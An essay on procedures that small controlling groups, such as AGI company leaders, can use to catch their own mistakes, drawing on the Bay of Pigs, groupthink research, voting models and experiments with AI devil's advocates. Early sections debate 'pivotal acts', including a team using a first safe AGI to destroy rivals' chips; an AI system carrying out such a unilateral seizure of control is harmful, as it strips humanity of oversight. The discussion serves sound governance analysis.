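# Institutional safeguards against error within a small controlling group

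## Small controlling groups and the errors well-meaning people make

A controlling group is a handful of people who jointly decide whether some far-reaching action goes ahead, with no one able to overrule them in time. The heads of the company that owns the world's most capable AI could be such a group, as could a president and a few advisers. Institutional safeguards against error are procedures the group adopts to catch its own mistakes before acting on them. For instance, it might appoint a member to argue the opposite case, or write down beforehand what would make it stop. Armies, intelligence agencies and operators of hazardous machinery have used such procedures for decades, and psychologists have tested several in the laboratory. Most of that experience comes from decisions that people make repeatedly and can partly undo, whereas a controlling group may get only one decision, on which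 everyone's survival depends.

### How a few people could come to decide for everyone

Much of the writing on this comes from people worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability across all kinds of mental work. One of their central ideas is the decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough for its holder to impose its will on everyone else. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's reference pages, points out that this depends on how powerful everyone else is, so a technology sufficient to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today.

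A group with such a lead could attempt a pivotal act, a single action that permanently removes a danger. The usual example is a team that builds the first safe AGI and uses it to stop everyone else from building an unsafe one, perhaps by destroying the chips that rival systems run on. People who use the term try to keep it narrow, so a measure that raised humanity's chances from 50 to 51 per cent would be very welcome but would not qualify, because the danger would remain.

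A few people could also end up in control without planning to. A government might take AGI development under its direct control, a scenario that Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) works through for the United States in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. Or a company might keep its best system to itself, which could leave a few executives in control. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, use the term internal deployment for making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to run this way first, largely for economic reasons. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour an AI company has, so a system that does their work pulls its owner further ahead and gives the owner reason to release less. Among the results they fear is a build-up of power that nobody outside the company detects.

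### Whether anyone should plan for it

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch objects even to intending a pivotal act. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Critch accepts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the first team to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. But Critch argues that this doesn't mean the first team should use its AI to wreck the others' hardware. Well before that point, the team would probably have startling capabilities to show influential outsiders, who could help bring in regulation.

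Critch predicts that planning to shut down rivals by force would make a team more prone to error. The team has to hire people who can live with a hostile stance toward the rest of the world, and it loses outside advice because other institutions keep their distance. Its members start to see a newcomer who questions the prevailing view as a possible defector. Once the team has the technology, it will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can defend themselves. Most of this happens before the team faces the decision for which it most needs good judgment. Critch does not support the prediction with a historical project.

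John Wentworth, who works on alignment (getting AI to pursue what its makers intend), replied in the comments below the essay that listing the drawbacks of acting alone isn't enough without comparing them with the alternative. Governments had by then seen frightening demonstrations of gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, and had not banned it. Wentworth thought a team acting alone was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed than the world's governments acting together. Another commenter doubted that acting alone is so easy. They argued that a team that melted the world's AI chips would make an enemy of every government, and that governments would rebuild the factories unless the team could defeat their armies and more or less govern in their place.

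Critch's follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, proposes that many states and companies reach the same result together, each making part of the change. Its example is a worldwide network of devices able to disable any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued that nothing weak enough to be safe could stop every other project, asked who would monitor every computer on Earth and what would happen to countries that refused. If that worry is right, the distributed approach may also lead to a controlling group, though later.

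Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defends the act as necessary. Soares grants that a competent worldwide collaboration would be better, but argues that none exists and that design by committee would go badly, judging by how committees run things now. The job therefore falls to whoever is in a position to prevent the catastrophe. Soares says this group should only end the danger, then hand the shaping of the future to some healthier process without locking in its own moral opinions or anyone else's.

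That limit guards against imposing the wrong values, but not against factual mistakes, such as believing that a rival is months from disaster when it is years away, or that an AI will do as its makers ask when it will not. Soares is hopeful partly because the serious researchers share so many assumptions, including moral humility and concern for future minds. Such agreement is reassuring about their motives but a little worrying where facts are concerned, because people who share assumptions also share the mistakes in them.

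How far one sides with Critch or with Soares probably depends most on how bad one expects things to get if nobody acts.

### Honest mistakes, in both directions

A good-faith error is a mistaken judgment by people who want a good outcome for everyone. Abuse of power is a different problem with different remedies. Courts, elections and divided command protect against someone who wants to misuse a position, and they are designed for a person who will resist them. Procedures against good-faith error depend on members wanting to know if they are wrong, since a would-be dictator can ignore any number of critical reviews. The distinction is less clear in practice, because ambition and fear of embarrassment also affect what honest people find convincing.

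A well-meaning group can err by acting when it should not, such as by sabotaging every rival laboratory over a danger that did not exist. It can also err by failing to act against a real danger. Most safeguards work by delaying or blocking action, so they tend to reduce errors of action but increase errors of inaction. In early 2020, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration held back many laboratories' own COVID-19 tests. This kept unproven tests out of use, but the virus spread largely unmeasured in the meantime.

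In Soares's view, wrongly failing to act leads to extinction, which is as final as the result of any mistaken action. But a group that waits can often still change course until its chance to act closes, which it cannot do after an irreversible act.

### Why the members miss the same thing

Several careful people should catch more mistakes than one, if they make different mistakes. In a small closed group, several things make members more likely to make the same mistakes. Founders recruit people who already agree with them. Members defer to a leader who has made a preference known. Urgency cuts short the search for alternatives, and secrecy keeps out the people most likely to see the problem. Effort already spent makes stopping feel like waste, so members tend to persist with a failing course, which psychologists call escalation of commitment.

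The American attempt to overthrow Fidel Castro in April 1961 had most of these features. About 1,400 Cuban exiles, trained by the CIA in Guatemala, landed at the Bay of Pigs on 17 April, and Castro's forces defeated them within three days. President Kennedy had approved the landing after weeks of meetings with able advisers. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, a digest of the official documents, lists repeated warnings. In January the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, told the defence secretary that the plan did not assure success and lacked detailed follow-up. In February Secretary of State Dean Rusk argued for delay. Richard Bissell, who led the project at the CIA, answered that Castro grew stronger every day, and in March added that the exile force could not hold together beyond early April. Kennedy wanted American involvement to be less visible,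 so within four days the CIA produced a new plan, moving the landing from the port of Trinidad to a swampy coast about 100 miles west. The Joint Chiefs preferred Trinidad but called the new site feasible.

On 31 March Rusk's deputy, Bowles (1961), told him in *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Bowles)* that the proposal was "profoundly disturbing". Bowles wrote that much time and money had gone into it and many able people had become emotionally involved, but that the government should not go ahead "simply because we are wound up and cannot stop". However, according to a chronology that the A-Mark Foundation reproduces, a CIA paper had warned in February that dismantling the operation might mean explosions in three or four Central American countries.

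At a White House meeting on 4 April, Senator William Fulbright spoke against the invasion, and Kennedy's other advisers there supported it. Kennedy kept the right to cancel until 24 hours before the landing. According to the State Department account, a telegram of 13 April from the marine colonel whose job had been to help prepare the exiles largely quieted the President's remaining doubts by praising their readiness.

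One mistaken belief persisted even after it had been corrected. Kennedy had taken comfort from the idea that a defeated force could slip into the mountains and fight on as guerrillas. On 29 March he asked whether something similar would work at the new site, and Bissell replied that the whole force would have to withdraw. Yet the inquiry that General Maxwell Taylor led afterwards found that the guerrilla option had greatly influenced Kennedy and the senior officials when they approved the landing. It also faulted the Joint Chiefs for giving the impression of approval despite their reservations.

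The psychologist Irving Janis made the case famous. His *Groupthink* starts from the question Kennedy asked afterwards, "How could we have been so stupid?" Janis blamed groupthink, a striving for agreement so strong that it suppresses criticism, rather than stupidity. Aldag's *Groupthink* (2022) sets out the model, in which cohesion among the members is the necessary cause. Insulation, a biased leader, similar backgrounds, a lack of methodical procedure and high stress also contribute. The symptoms include an illusion of invulnerability, self-censorship, pressure on dissenters and "mindguards", members who shield the group from unwelcome facts. Such a group considers few alternatives and makes no plans for failure.

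Groupthink theory has fared much worse with researchers than with the public. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in the theory's first 25 years, and none that supported the whole chain from causes through symptoms to defective decisions. Aldag reports that Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the theory's predictions in an experiment in 2000. Two held up, and seven came out significantly in the opposite direction.

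The evidence supports some parts of the groupthink theory better than others. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed case studies and eleven laboratory studies and found little support for cohesion as a cause; in some experiments close-knit groups censored themselves less. The evidence for directive leadership was much stronger. In a 1985 experiment by Carrie Leana, groups with directive leaders discussed fewer solutions and accepted the leader's, although members agreed with it less in private. Surprisingly, two reanalyses of the historical cases, by Clark McCauley and by Philip Tetlock and colleagues, found that time pressure did not predict groupthink. McCauley's best predictors were insulation, a leader who promotes a favoured option, and similarity among members. The reanalyses rely on eight to ten famous cases, so they cannot settle much. Even the evidence on leaders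 is incomplete, because the experiments that Turner and Pratkanis surveyed show directive leaders narrowing the discussion but hardly ever show worse decisions as a result.

The Bay of Pigs may be a poor example of groupthink. *Revisiting the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam Decisions 25 Years Later*, by Roderick Kramer (1998), draws on declassified documents and memoirs and concludes that Kennedy judged the options mainly by their political consequences, and that the wish to keep the group together mattered less than Janis thought. If so, a more argumentative meeting might have changed little, since military objections would not have addressed the President's main concern.

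McCauley's reanalysis, as Esser describes it, also distinguishes people who only go along in public from people the group has persuaded, and puts the Bay of Pigs among the cases of going along. Members who are merely complying already have objections, so the remedy is a safe way to voice them. If the group has persuaded its members, nobody holds the objections any more, and someone has to construct them.

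### Six safeguards, and what has to happen for them to work

A controlling group could adopt any of the following.

- A devil's advocate is a person whom the group assigns to argue against the favoured view, whatever that person believes.
- A red team is a separate team that attacks a plan or assessment, or works the problem afresh from another side.
- A pre-mortem is an exercise in which planners assume that their plan has failed and write down why.
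- An abort criterion is an observable condition, written down in advance, on which the group must stop the action.
- Staged commitment means splitting an action into steps, each needing fresh approval and each as reversible as possible.
- Outside review is examination by people who neither belong to the controlling group nor depend on it, under arrangements that protect its secrets.

For a safeguard to prevent a mistake, someone has to raise an objection, the decision-makers have to hear it, and it has to change the decision. There were plenty of objections to the Bay of Pigs plan in 1961, but they did not always reach Kennedy clearly. Bowles sent his memorandum to Rusk, so it could influence Kennedy only if Rusk took it further, and the Joint Chiefs expressed their doubts in a way that was taken as consent. Kennedy did change the plan because of his own misgivings, but the change made it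 militarily worse, because the Joint Chiefs rated the new landing site below the original.

Devil's advocates, red teams and pre-mortems mostly help to produce objections. Abort criteria and staged commitments affect the decision itself. Abort criteria set in advance how the group will respond to a bad sign, and staged commitments require it to decide again before continuing. Outside reviewers can raise problems that insiders would miss, but whether the group must listen depends on the powers it has given the reviewers.

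## How much protection a check adds: a simple model

Producing an objection, getting it heard and getting it acted on can each fail, so the chance that a safeguard stops a given mistake is a product:

chance of stopping the mistake = chance produced × chance heard × chance acted on

Each chance is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded, so "chance heard" means the chance that decision-makers hear an objection somebody has already produced. We can therefore multiply the chances even if the steps influence one another. An objection counts as produced only if it identifies the real flaw.

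Nobody has measured these chances for a controlling group, so the numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose that 10% of a group's far-reaching plans are mistaken. Its red team finds the flaw in a mistaken plan 70% of the time, the decision-makers properly hear half of what the team finds, and they act on half of what they hear. The safeguard then stops 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 17.5% of mistakes, so the error rate falls only from 10% to about 8.3%, even though the team finds most of the flaws.

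Hiring better critics, who raise the chance of finding a flaw from 0.7 to 0.9, lowers the error rate only to about 7.8%. Keeping the same critics but raising each of the other two chances to 0.8 lowers it to about 5.5%. Even a red team that found every flaw would leave the rate at 7.5%, because three-quarters of its findings would still have no effect.

A second red team helps less than one might expect, for the same reason. If it also finds 70% of flaws, independently of the first, the two together find 91%. But if both report to the same inattentive chair, who either takes in the criticism or doesn't, the error rate is still about 7.7%. Giving the second team its own route to a decision would lower the rate to 6.8%.

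So it matters which step is weakest. More critics would probably have added little protection in the Bay of Pigs decision, but they might help a group whose members have all persuaded one another.

### What an objection is worth when it was bound to come

Critics object to sound plans as well as bad ones, so the decision-makers have to judge how seriously to take an objection. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a plan is bad after someone objects equal the odds beforehand, multiplied by the fraction of bad plans that person objects to and divided by the fraction of sound plans they object to.

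At the same illustrative 10% error rate, the odds that a plan is bad are 1 to 9. If a critic objects to 70% of bad plans and 20% of sound ones, the ratio of those rates is 3.5, and an objection raises the probability that the plan is bad to 28%. If the critic objects to only 5% of sound plans, an objection raises it to 61% and silence lowers it to about 3%. If the critic objects to everything, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 10%.

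This is a problem for devil's advocates. Because their job is to object, their objecting carries no information, though their arguments still might. If an advocate had pointed out in 1961 that a beaten force could not reach the mountains from the new landing site, anyone could have checked it on a map. An assigned critic is therefore useful to the extent that others can verify the critic's arguments. How often assigned critics find good arguments has to be determined by experiment.

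Predictable bias can also make advice more informative. Building on a 1985 model by Calvert, Myers (1998) argues in *When biased advice is a good thing* that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser warns a leader in a way that a neutral adviser's recommendation cannot. For example, an adviser who is very keen on action might oppose only 20% of bad plans and 1% of sound ones. This adviser would miss most mistakes, but their objection would raise the probability that a plan is bad from 10% to 69%.

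Whether a leader should prefer an adviser with an opposing bias depends on what advisers can find out. Evans and Reiche (2023), in *When Is a Contrarian Adviser Optimal?*, compare a contrarian, who is biased against what the decision-maker would do without advice, with a conformist, who is biased toward it. If advisers can acquire only coarse information, the contrarian acquires more of it on average and is the better choice. If they are fully informed, or can easily learn fine detail, the better choice depends on the probability distribution over possible states of the world. When that distribution is symmetric, the conformist is better if middling states are the most likely, and the contrarian is better if the likely states cluster at two separate points. A group that thinks a danger is either imminent or almost absent seems closer to the two-cluster case.

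False alarms also do harm. Out of 100 plans in the illustration, the critic who objects to 70% of bad plans and 20% of sound ones will oppose 7 of the 10 bad plans and 18 of the 90 sound ones. If the group drops every plan the critic opposes, it gives up 18 good actions to avoid 7 bad ones. That is worthwhile only if a bad action does more than about 2.6 times as much harm as giving up a good one. An irreversible bad action seems likely to exceed that ratio easily, unless one agrees with Soares that failing to act also ends in extinction. Anyone who does will put the two harms much closer together and may reject the same critic.

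### How many members have to agree

A group also needs a rule for turning several opinions into one decision. At one extreme, any member can act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this produces too much action even if everybody wants the common good. Each person estimates the value of an action with some random error, and the action goes ahead if the most optimistic person thinks it worthwhile. The more people there are, the further the highest estimate tends to lie above the truth. If each of N people wrongly approves a bad action with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

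One example from Bostrom and colleagues is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction and at first vowed to tell nobody. Other physicists may well have made the same choice. When war broke out, Rotblat decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. According to the paper, this set off the British atomic project. Rotblat later concluded that the German threat had been smaller than it seemed.

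As an illustration, take five members who each approve 10% of bad actions and 90% of good ones, and whose errors are independent.

| Approvals needed, out of five | Chance a bad action goes ahead | Chance a good action goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 99.999% |
| Three | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| Four | 0.05% | 92% |
| Five | 0.001% | 59% |

Unanimity almost eliminates errors of action, but it blocks two in five good actions because any one member can stop them. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, where the most pessimistic member decides. They point to the UN Security Council, whose five permanent members can each veto a resolution.

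The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, worked out when a stricter rule is worth its cost. They imagine two reviewers and ask what the organisation should do if they disagree. Suppose a share α of proposals is good, a good one gains x₁ and a bad one loses x₂, and a reviewer approves good ones with probability p₁ and bad ones with probability p₂. Requiring both approvals is better than requiring either one when

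(1 − α) · x₂ · p₂(1 − p₂) > α · x₁ · p₁(1 − p₁)

The organisation should require both approvals if the proposals that divide its reviewers do more harm than good on average. With the illustrative 90% and 10%, the terms in p cancel. If nine proposals in ten are good, a second approval is therefore worth requiring when the harm from a bad action is more than nine times the benefit of a good one.

By the same reasoning, if four of five members approve and one refuses, the odds that the action is good are 9 × 9³, or 6,561 to 1. On these numbers, letting the lone dissenter block the action makes sense only if a mistake would be more than 6,561 times as bad as success would be good. Some people would accept that ratio for an action that risked human extinction, but not if they thought inaction was also likely to cause it.

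Bostrom and colleagues favour a norm against acting or vetoing alone. In their simulations with five people, a majority vote did nearly as well as a decision-maker who knew the action's true value. If no vote is possible, each person can correct for the curse privately by asking how good the action would look if everyone else had declined to take it. In one of their examples, where the action's value and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, a sole decision-maker should require an estimate above zero, one of two people should require at least 0.54, and one of four should require 1. The curse therefore affects people who act on their first estimate. The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that many people miss this and wrongly think the curse applies to all agents.

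A norm against acting alone could also silence whistleblowers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, and most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures, and that the imagined vote could include outsiders. They also allow that the unilateralist's curse may have been useful in the past, by offsetting too much deference to authority. That last point seems important for a secretive controlling group, whose members may already be far too reluctant to break ranks.

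### When the members make the same mistake

Sah and Stiglitz conclude that an organisation with enough fallible reviewers, suitably arranged, could make perfect decisions, and that only cost prevents it. Suppose four of the illustrative members form two pairs, and an action is approved if both members of either pair support it. Bad actions then pass 2% of the time and good ones 96%, both better than with a single member. Further layers improve both figures again.

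This works only if the reviewers' errors are independent. If several checks share a source of error, they can all fail at once, which is called common-cause failure. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines the term for equipment as multiple component failures from shared root causes.

If a fifth of the five members' errors are shared, perhaps because they all rely on one faulty intelligence report, all five will be wrong together on 2% of bad actions. The unanimity rule then fails about 2% of the time instead of 0.001%, roughly 2,000 times as often. Enlarging the group doesn't help, because new members who read the same report make the same mistake. A simple majority fails about 2.5% of the time, so unanimity has lost nearly all its safety advantage, but it still blocks more than a third of good actions.

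Shared error can also make a unanimous vote weaker evidence than a split one. If nine proposals in ten are good, and wrongful refusals are shared to the same degree, the odds that an action is good are about 290 to 1 after a unanimous vote in favour and about 13,000 to 1 after a vote of four to one in favour. The odds are higher after the split vote because the single refusal rules out the case in which everyone has made the same mistake. This result depends on the invented assumption that a shared mistake affects every member, so it is not a reason to prefer split votes, but it does give some reason to be suspicious of easy unanimity.

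The best-known test of whether separate workers make separate mistakes comes from software. Engineers had proposed having several teams independently write versions of the same program, then running them all and taking the majority's answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide whether radar echoes justified launching an anti-missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 trial cases before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

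Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, when independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases at limited precision. The most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as others. Drawing programmers from two universities did not prevent shared faults either, since all the common faults that Knight and Leveson had examined by then appeared at both.

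Knight and Leveson's explanation is that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They limited the result to one small program and did not conclude that voting was useless. Proponents of the method still objected, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing the work.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. It obtained 48 working versions from five families of tools in three programming languages. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of a million cases, against 115 expected. Taking the majority answer of three versions still cut average failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst trio 419 times, so voting removed mistakes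 peculiar to one program but not those that many programs shared. Most of the shared failures came from using the wrong circle in a geometry problem.

Variety among the reviewers helps somewhat. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs by twelve AI models on 224 problems. Voting among three versions gave 43% of the improvement expected if the versions had failed independently, and less than 30% when one model had written all three. A controlling group that consulted several copies of the same AI about its plan would probably get fewer independent opinions than the number of copies suggests.

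Checks can also lose their independence when people carry them out. Westbrook and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, had observers watch nurses at a children's hospital, where policy required a second nurse to check many of the doses. The nurses nearly always complied, but only 36 of the 3,563 required checks were independent, and in 92.5% the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. These checks brought no significant reduction in errors, though the study was observational, so other differences between doses could have hidden some benefit. A later review, *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, recommends that the second nurse work from the original order and finish before looking at the first nurse's check. Members of a controlling group could do something similar by writing down their judgments before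 the leader speaks.

### What the model leaves out

The size of the shared part matters more than almost any other number here, and it is very hard to estimate. The nuclear industry has decades of equipment records to work from. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for one category of motor-driven pump, about 1% of failure events in pairs of pumps disable both, rising to about 3.5% when the environment causes the failure. Even these estimates are becoming harder to make, because recorded common-cause failures at American plants fell from about 33 a year around 2000 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020.

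The figures for people rest on much weaker evidence. Nuclear analysts use a formula that assumes a person who has failed at one task is more likely to fail at the next. At the level they call high dependence, a step with a 10% chance of failure on its own has a 55% chance if the previous step failed. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) notes that analysts have used these values for over four decades without a documented basis. Its preliminary estimates, for eight pairs of actions by student reactor operators, range from about 20% dependence to complete dependence. These estimates concern one operator's successive steps, so they give little guidance about separate reviewers.

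The three chances in the product can also affect one another. A critic who objects more often will raise more of the right objections, but colleagues may stop listening. Members may examine a plan less closely because they know a red team will. And the model treats every response to an objection as an improvement, but Kennedy's change of landing site was not one.

Very small failure rates deserve particular suspicion, partly because the calculation behind them may be wrong. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when software must be extremely reliable, no experiment can justify assuming that separate versions fail independently. The same difficulty applies to the 0.001% failure rate for unanimity. To confirm it by trial, a group would have to vote on several hundred thousand bad proposals, but a controlling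 group may face only one decision. It would have to guess how much of its members' error is shared from what they have in common, such as their sources of information and the AI systems they consult.

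## Devil's advocates and real disagreement in experiments

If the members of a group make the same mistakes, the easiest way to create disagreement is to tell one of them to disagree. Management researchers and psychologists have tested this for decades. Their results conflict, partly because some studies compared the assigned critic with no critic and others with a person who really disagreed.

### Assigned critics, counter-plans and real dissenters

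A devil's advocate attacks the favoured plan but doesn't have to offer another. Dialectical inquiry also requires someone to argue for a full counter-plan. The management researcher Richard Cosier calls this requirement the fundamental difference between the two methods, and suggests that a group might get the benefit of examining its assumptions without a counter-plan. Authentic dissent comes from someone who holds the opposing view, whether or not anyone asked them to dissent.

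In the Bay of Pigs meetings, a devil's advocate could have asked how 1,400 men would hold a beach against Castro's army, and would not have needed to propose an alternative. Dialectical inquiry would have required someone to work out what else to do with the exiles, which was a hard problem because the CIA had warned about disbanding them. Senator Fulbright was an authentic dissenter who opposed the invasion because he thought it was wrong.

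The appeal of assigning a devil's advocate is mostly social. In a book extract published as Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth observes that people want the stimulating effects of dissent without the conflict and dislike that come with it. But a devil's advocate gains little by challenging the dominant view zealously, and so often fails to do it vigorously, according to another book extract, Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams*.

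### Better than no challenge at all

Schwenk and Cosier (1980), in *Effects of the expert, devil's advocate, and dialectical inquiry methods*, compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with the expert approach, in which decision-makers receive a single unchallenged recommendation. They measured how well people made predictions. Many early comparisons used a task in which a person repeatedly estimates an unknown quantity from several partly reliable clues. The task is convenient because it has a right answer, but it differs greatly from a committee arguing over a plan. Schweiger and Finger (1984) called the earlier findings equivocal. Their own results suggested that the order of presentation might matter, and they doubted that experimenters had applied the two methods properly.

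Later experiments used groups. In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry with groups that sought consensus. Both methods led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry led to better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But the consensus groups were more satisfied and more eager to keep working together.

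Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, found that groups using either method outperformed the average of their own members, while consensus groups did not. A likely reason for the better decisions is that structured argument drew on members' abilities that went unused in friendlier discussion.

It remains unsettled whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, found that groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose a better recommendation than groups using dialectical inquiry or the expert approach. But in two experiments described in *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), business students and experienced managers played a management game, and dialectical inquiry left groups better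 placed for the long term than devil's advocacy or consensus did. Participants also liked it more.

Pooling the studies has not settled the dispute. *A meta‐analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* (Schwenk, 1989) reached different conclusions from an earlier review of the same experiments. Schwenk's second meta-analysis, in 1990, found devil's advocacy more effective than the expert approach.

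An assigned critic is probably better than no critic, but a group deciding whether to appoint one should also ask how much a real dissenter would add.

### Weaker than someone who means it

*Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent*, by Nemeth and colleagues, compared authentic dissent with a devil's advocate and with no dissent. The blog post *Is "Devil's Advocate" a bad way to improve decision making?* reproduces its findings. People who met authentic dissent had a greater proportion of original thoughts than people in the other two groups. They also considered the opposite position more and changed their attitudes more. The devil's advocate led people to think up further support for their initial view. For a controlling group, this could be worse than no effect, because members who have rehearsed their answers to a critic may go ahead with more confidence, believing that they have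 tested the plan.

The people in that experiment did not know what the advocate really thought, so doubts about sincerity may explain the result. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, therefore added advocates whose true opinion the group knew. Some agreed with the position they had to argue, and others did not. This time they measured the quantity and quality of the solutions that people produced. Authentic dissent did better than every version of the devil's advocate, including the one known to agree with the position.

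A group with one real doubter might name that person its official devil's advocate to help. If the result of that last comparison holds more widely, the title could weaken the doubter, perhaps because colleagues start to hear the objections as part of the job.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied the tendency of groups to seek evidence for the option they already favour. They put 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations into groups of three. In some groups all three members had individually preferred the same option, and in others they were split. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the advocate to prevent a one-sided search. Confidence played an important part in this, presumably because people who discover that a colleague disagrees become less sure of themselves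 and more willing to look at contrary evidence. With only about 67 groups spread over four conditions, the experiment cannot show very precisely how much better real disagreement was.

An assigned advocate may still be useful where real disagreement already exists. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009), groups of three made a series of decisions about dividing money between two alternatives. Escalation of commitment fell in groups that had both different initial preferences among their members and a devil's advocate. The advocate may have made it safer for the minority to disagree, or kept the argument going after the minority would have dropped it. Less escalation isn't always better, because it is occasionally right to put more money into a course that has already lost some.

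### Why the findings differ

Much of the conflict between the findings disappears if an assigned critic helps, but less than a real dissenter does. The bolstering result is harder to reconcile with the rest because it suggests that an advocate can strengthen the view that needed testing.

The studies measured different outcomes, which probably explains some of the difference in results. The management researchers mostly judged a group's final recommendation, whereas Nemeth's first experiment examined what people thought. A person could privately become surer of an opinion and still agree to a better plan. Original thoughts need not lead to a good decision, and a change of attitude is an improvement only if the dissenter was right. In an interview with Schlitz, *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth argues that even a mistaken challenger frees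 the others, because a majority's power lies in its unanimity. On that view, a group can benefit from a dissenter even when it shouldn't follow the dissenter's advice.

Authentic dissent may work better partly because it is evidence about the plan. A colleague who has the same facts and sincerely disagrees gives the others some reason to think the plan is bad, whereas an assigned critic was bound to object. This is unlikely to be the whole advantage, because the advocate whom everybody knew to believe the assigned case offered much the same evidence and still did worse. Nemeth's own explanation is that nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending.

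A critic's sincerity should matter less when members can recognise the right answer once they have the facts, as with the route to the mountains in 1961. If the question is whether a rival laboratory is months from disaster, members can check much less for themselves and are more likely to be influenced by whether the critic seems sincere.

### AI systems as devil's advocates

Recent experiments have given the role of devil's advocate to AI, which has no friendships or career at stake. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) gives the usual reasons: constantly playing the antagonist strains a human member's relations with the team, and people argue superficially for things they don't believe.

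In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chiang, Lu and colleagues asked 350 people in 120 small groups to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group also received predictions from an AI model, which were right 66% of the time overall but only 48% of the time for Black defendants with relatively few previous offences, whom the experimenters had left out of the model's training data. A devil's advocate built on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, argued against either the AI model's prediction or the group's initial majority opinion. In some groups it gave three criticisms at the start, and in others it joined the discussion and replied to people's arguments.

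Only the interactive advocate that argued against the model's prediction made groups significantly more accurate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, which for right-or-wrong answers is at most about seven percentage points. The result was barely significant (p = 0.047) and was one of four comparisons, so it could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came on kinds of defendant that were in the training data. The advocate had no reliable effect on the kind that was missing from it, where the groups most needed help.

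The advocates that challenged the majority opinion had no significant effect on accuracy. This version is the closest to the traditional role, and the one a like-minded controlling group would need. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the AI's arguments were not persuasive enough, or that attacking people's own opinions made them less willing to talk. Discussions were indeed shorter when the interactive advocate challenged the majority than when it challenged the model. Current AI systems are far more capable than GPT-3.5, so their arguments would probably be more persuasive, though that may help less with people's reluctance to talk.

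*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain. 138 groups of three chatted online about which of three candidates should get an academic job. Each member saw some ratings that everyone had and some that nobody else had, and the group had to combine them to identify the best candidate. An AI facilitator built on GPT-5 followed the conversation without seeing any ratings. When it judged that a message would help, it summarised the discussion, prompted a quiet member, or played devil's advocate against an early consensus. Groups chose correctly 32.6% of the time without the facilitator and 56.5% of the time with it, whether it wrote to members privately or to the whole group.

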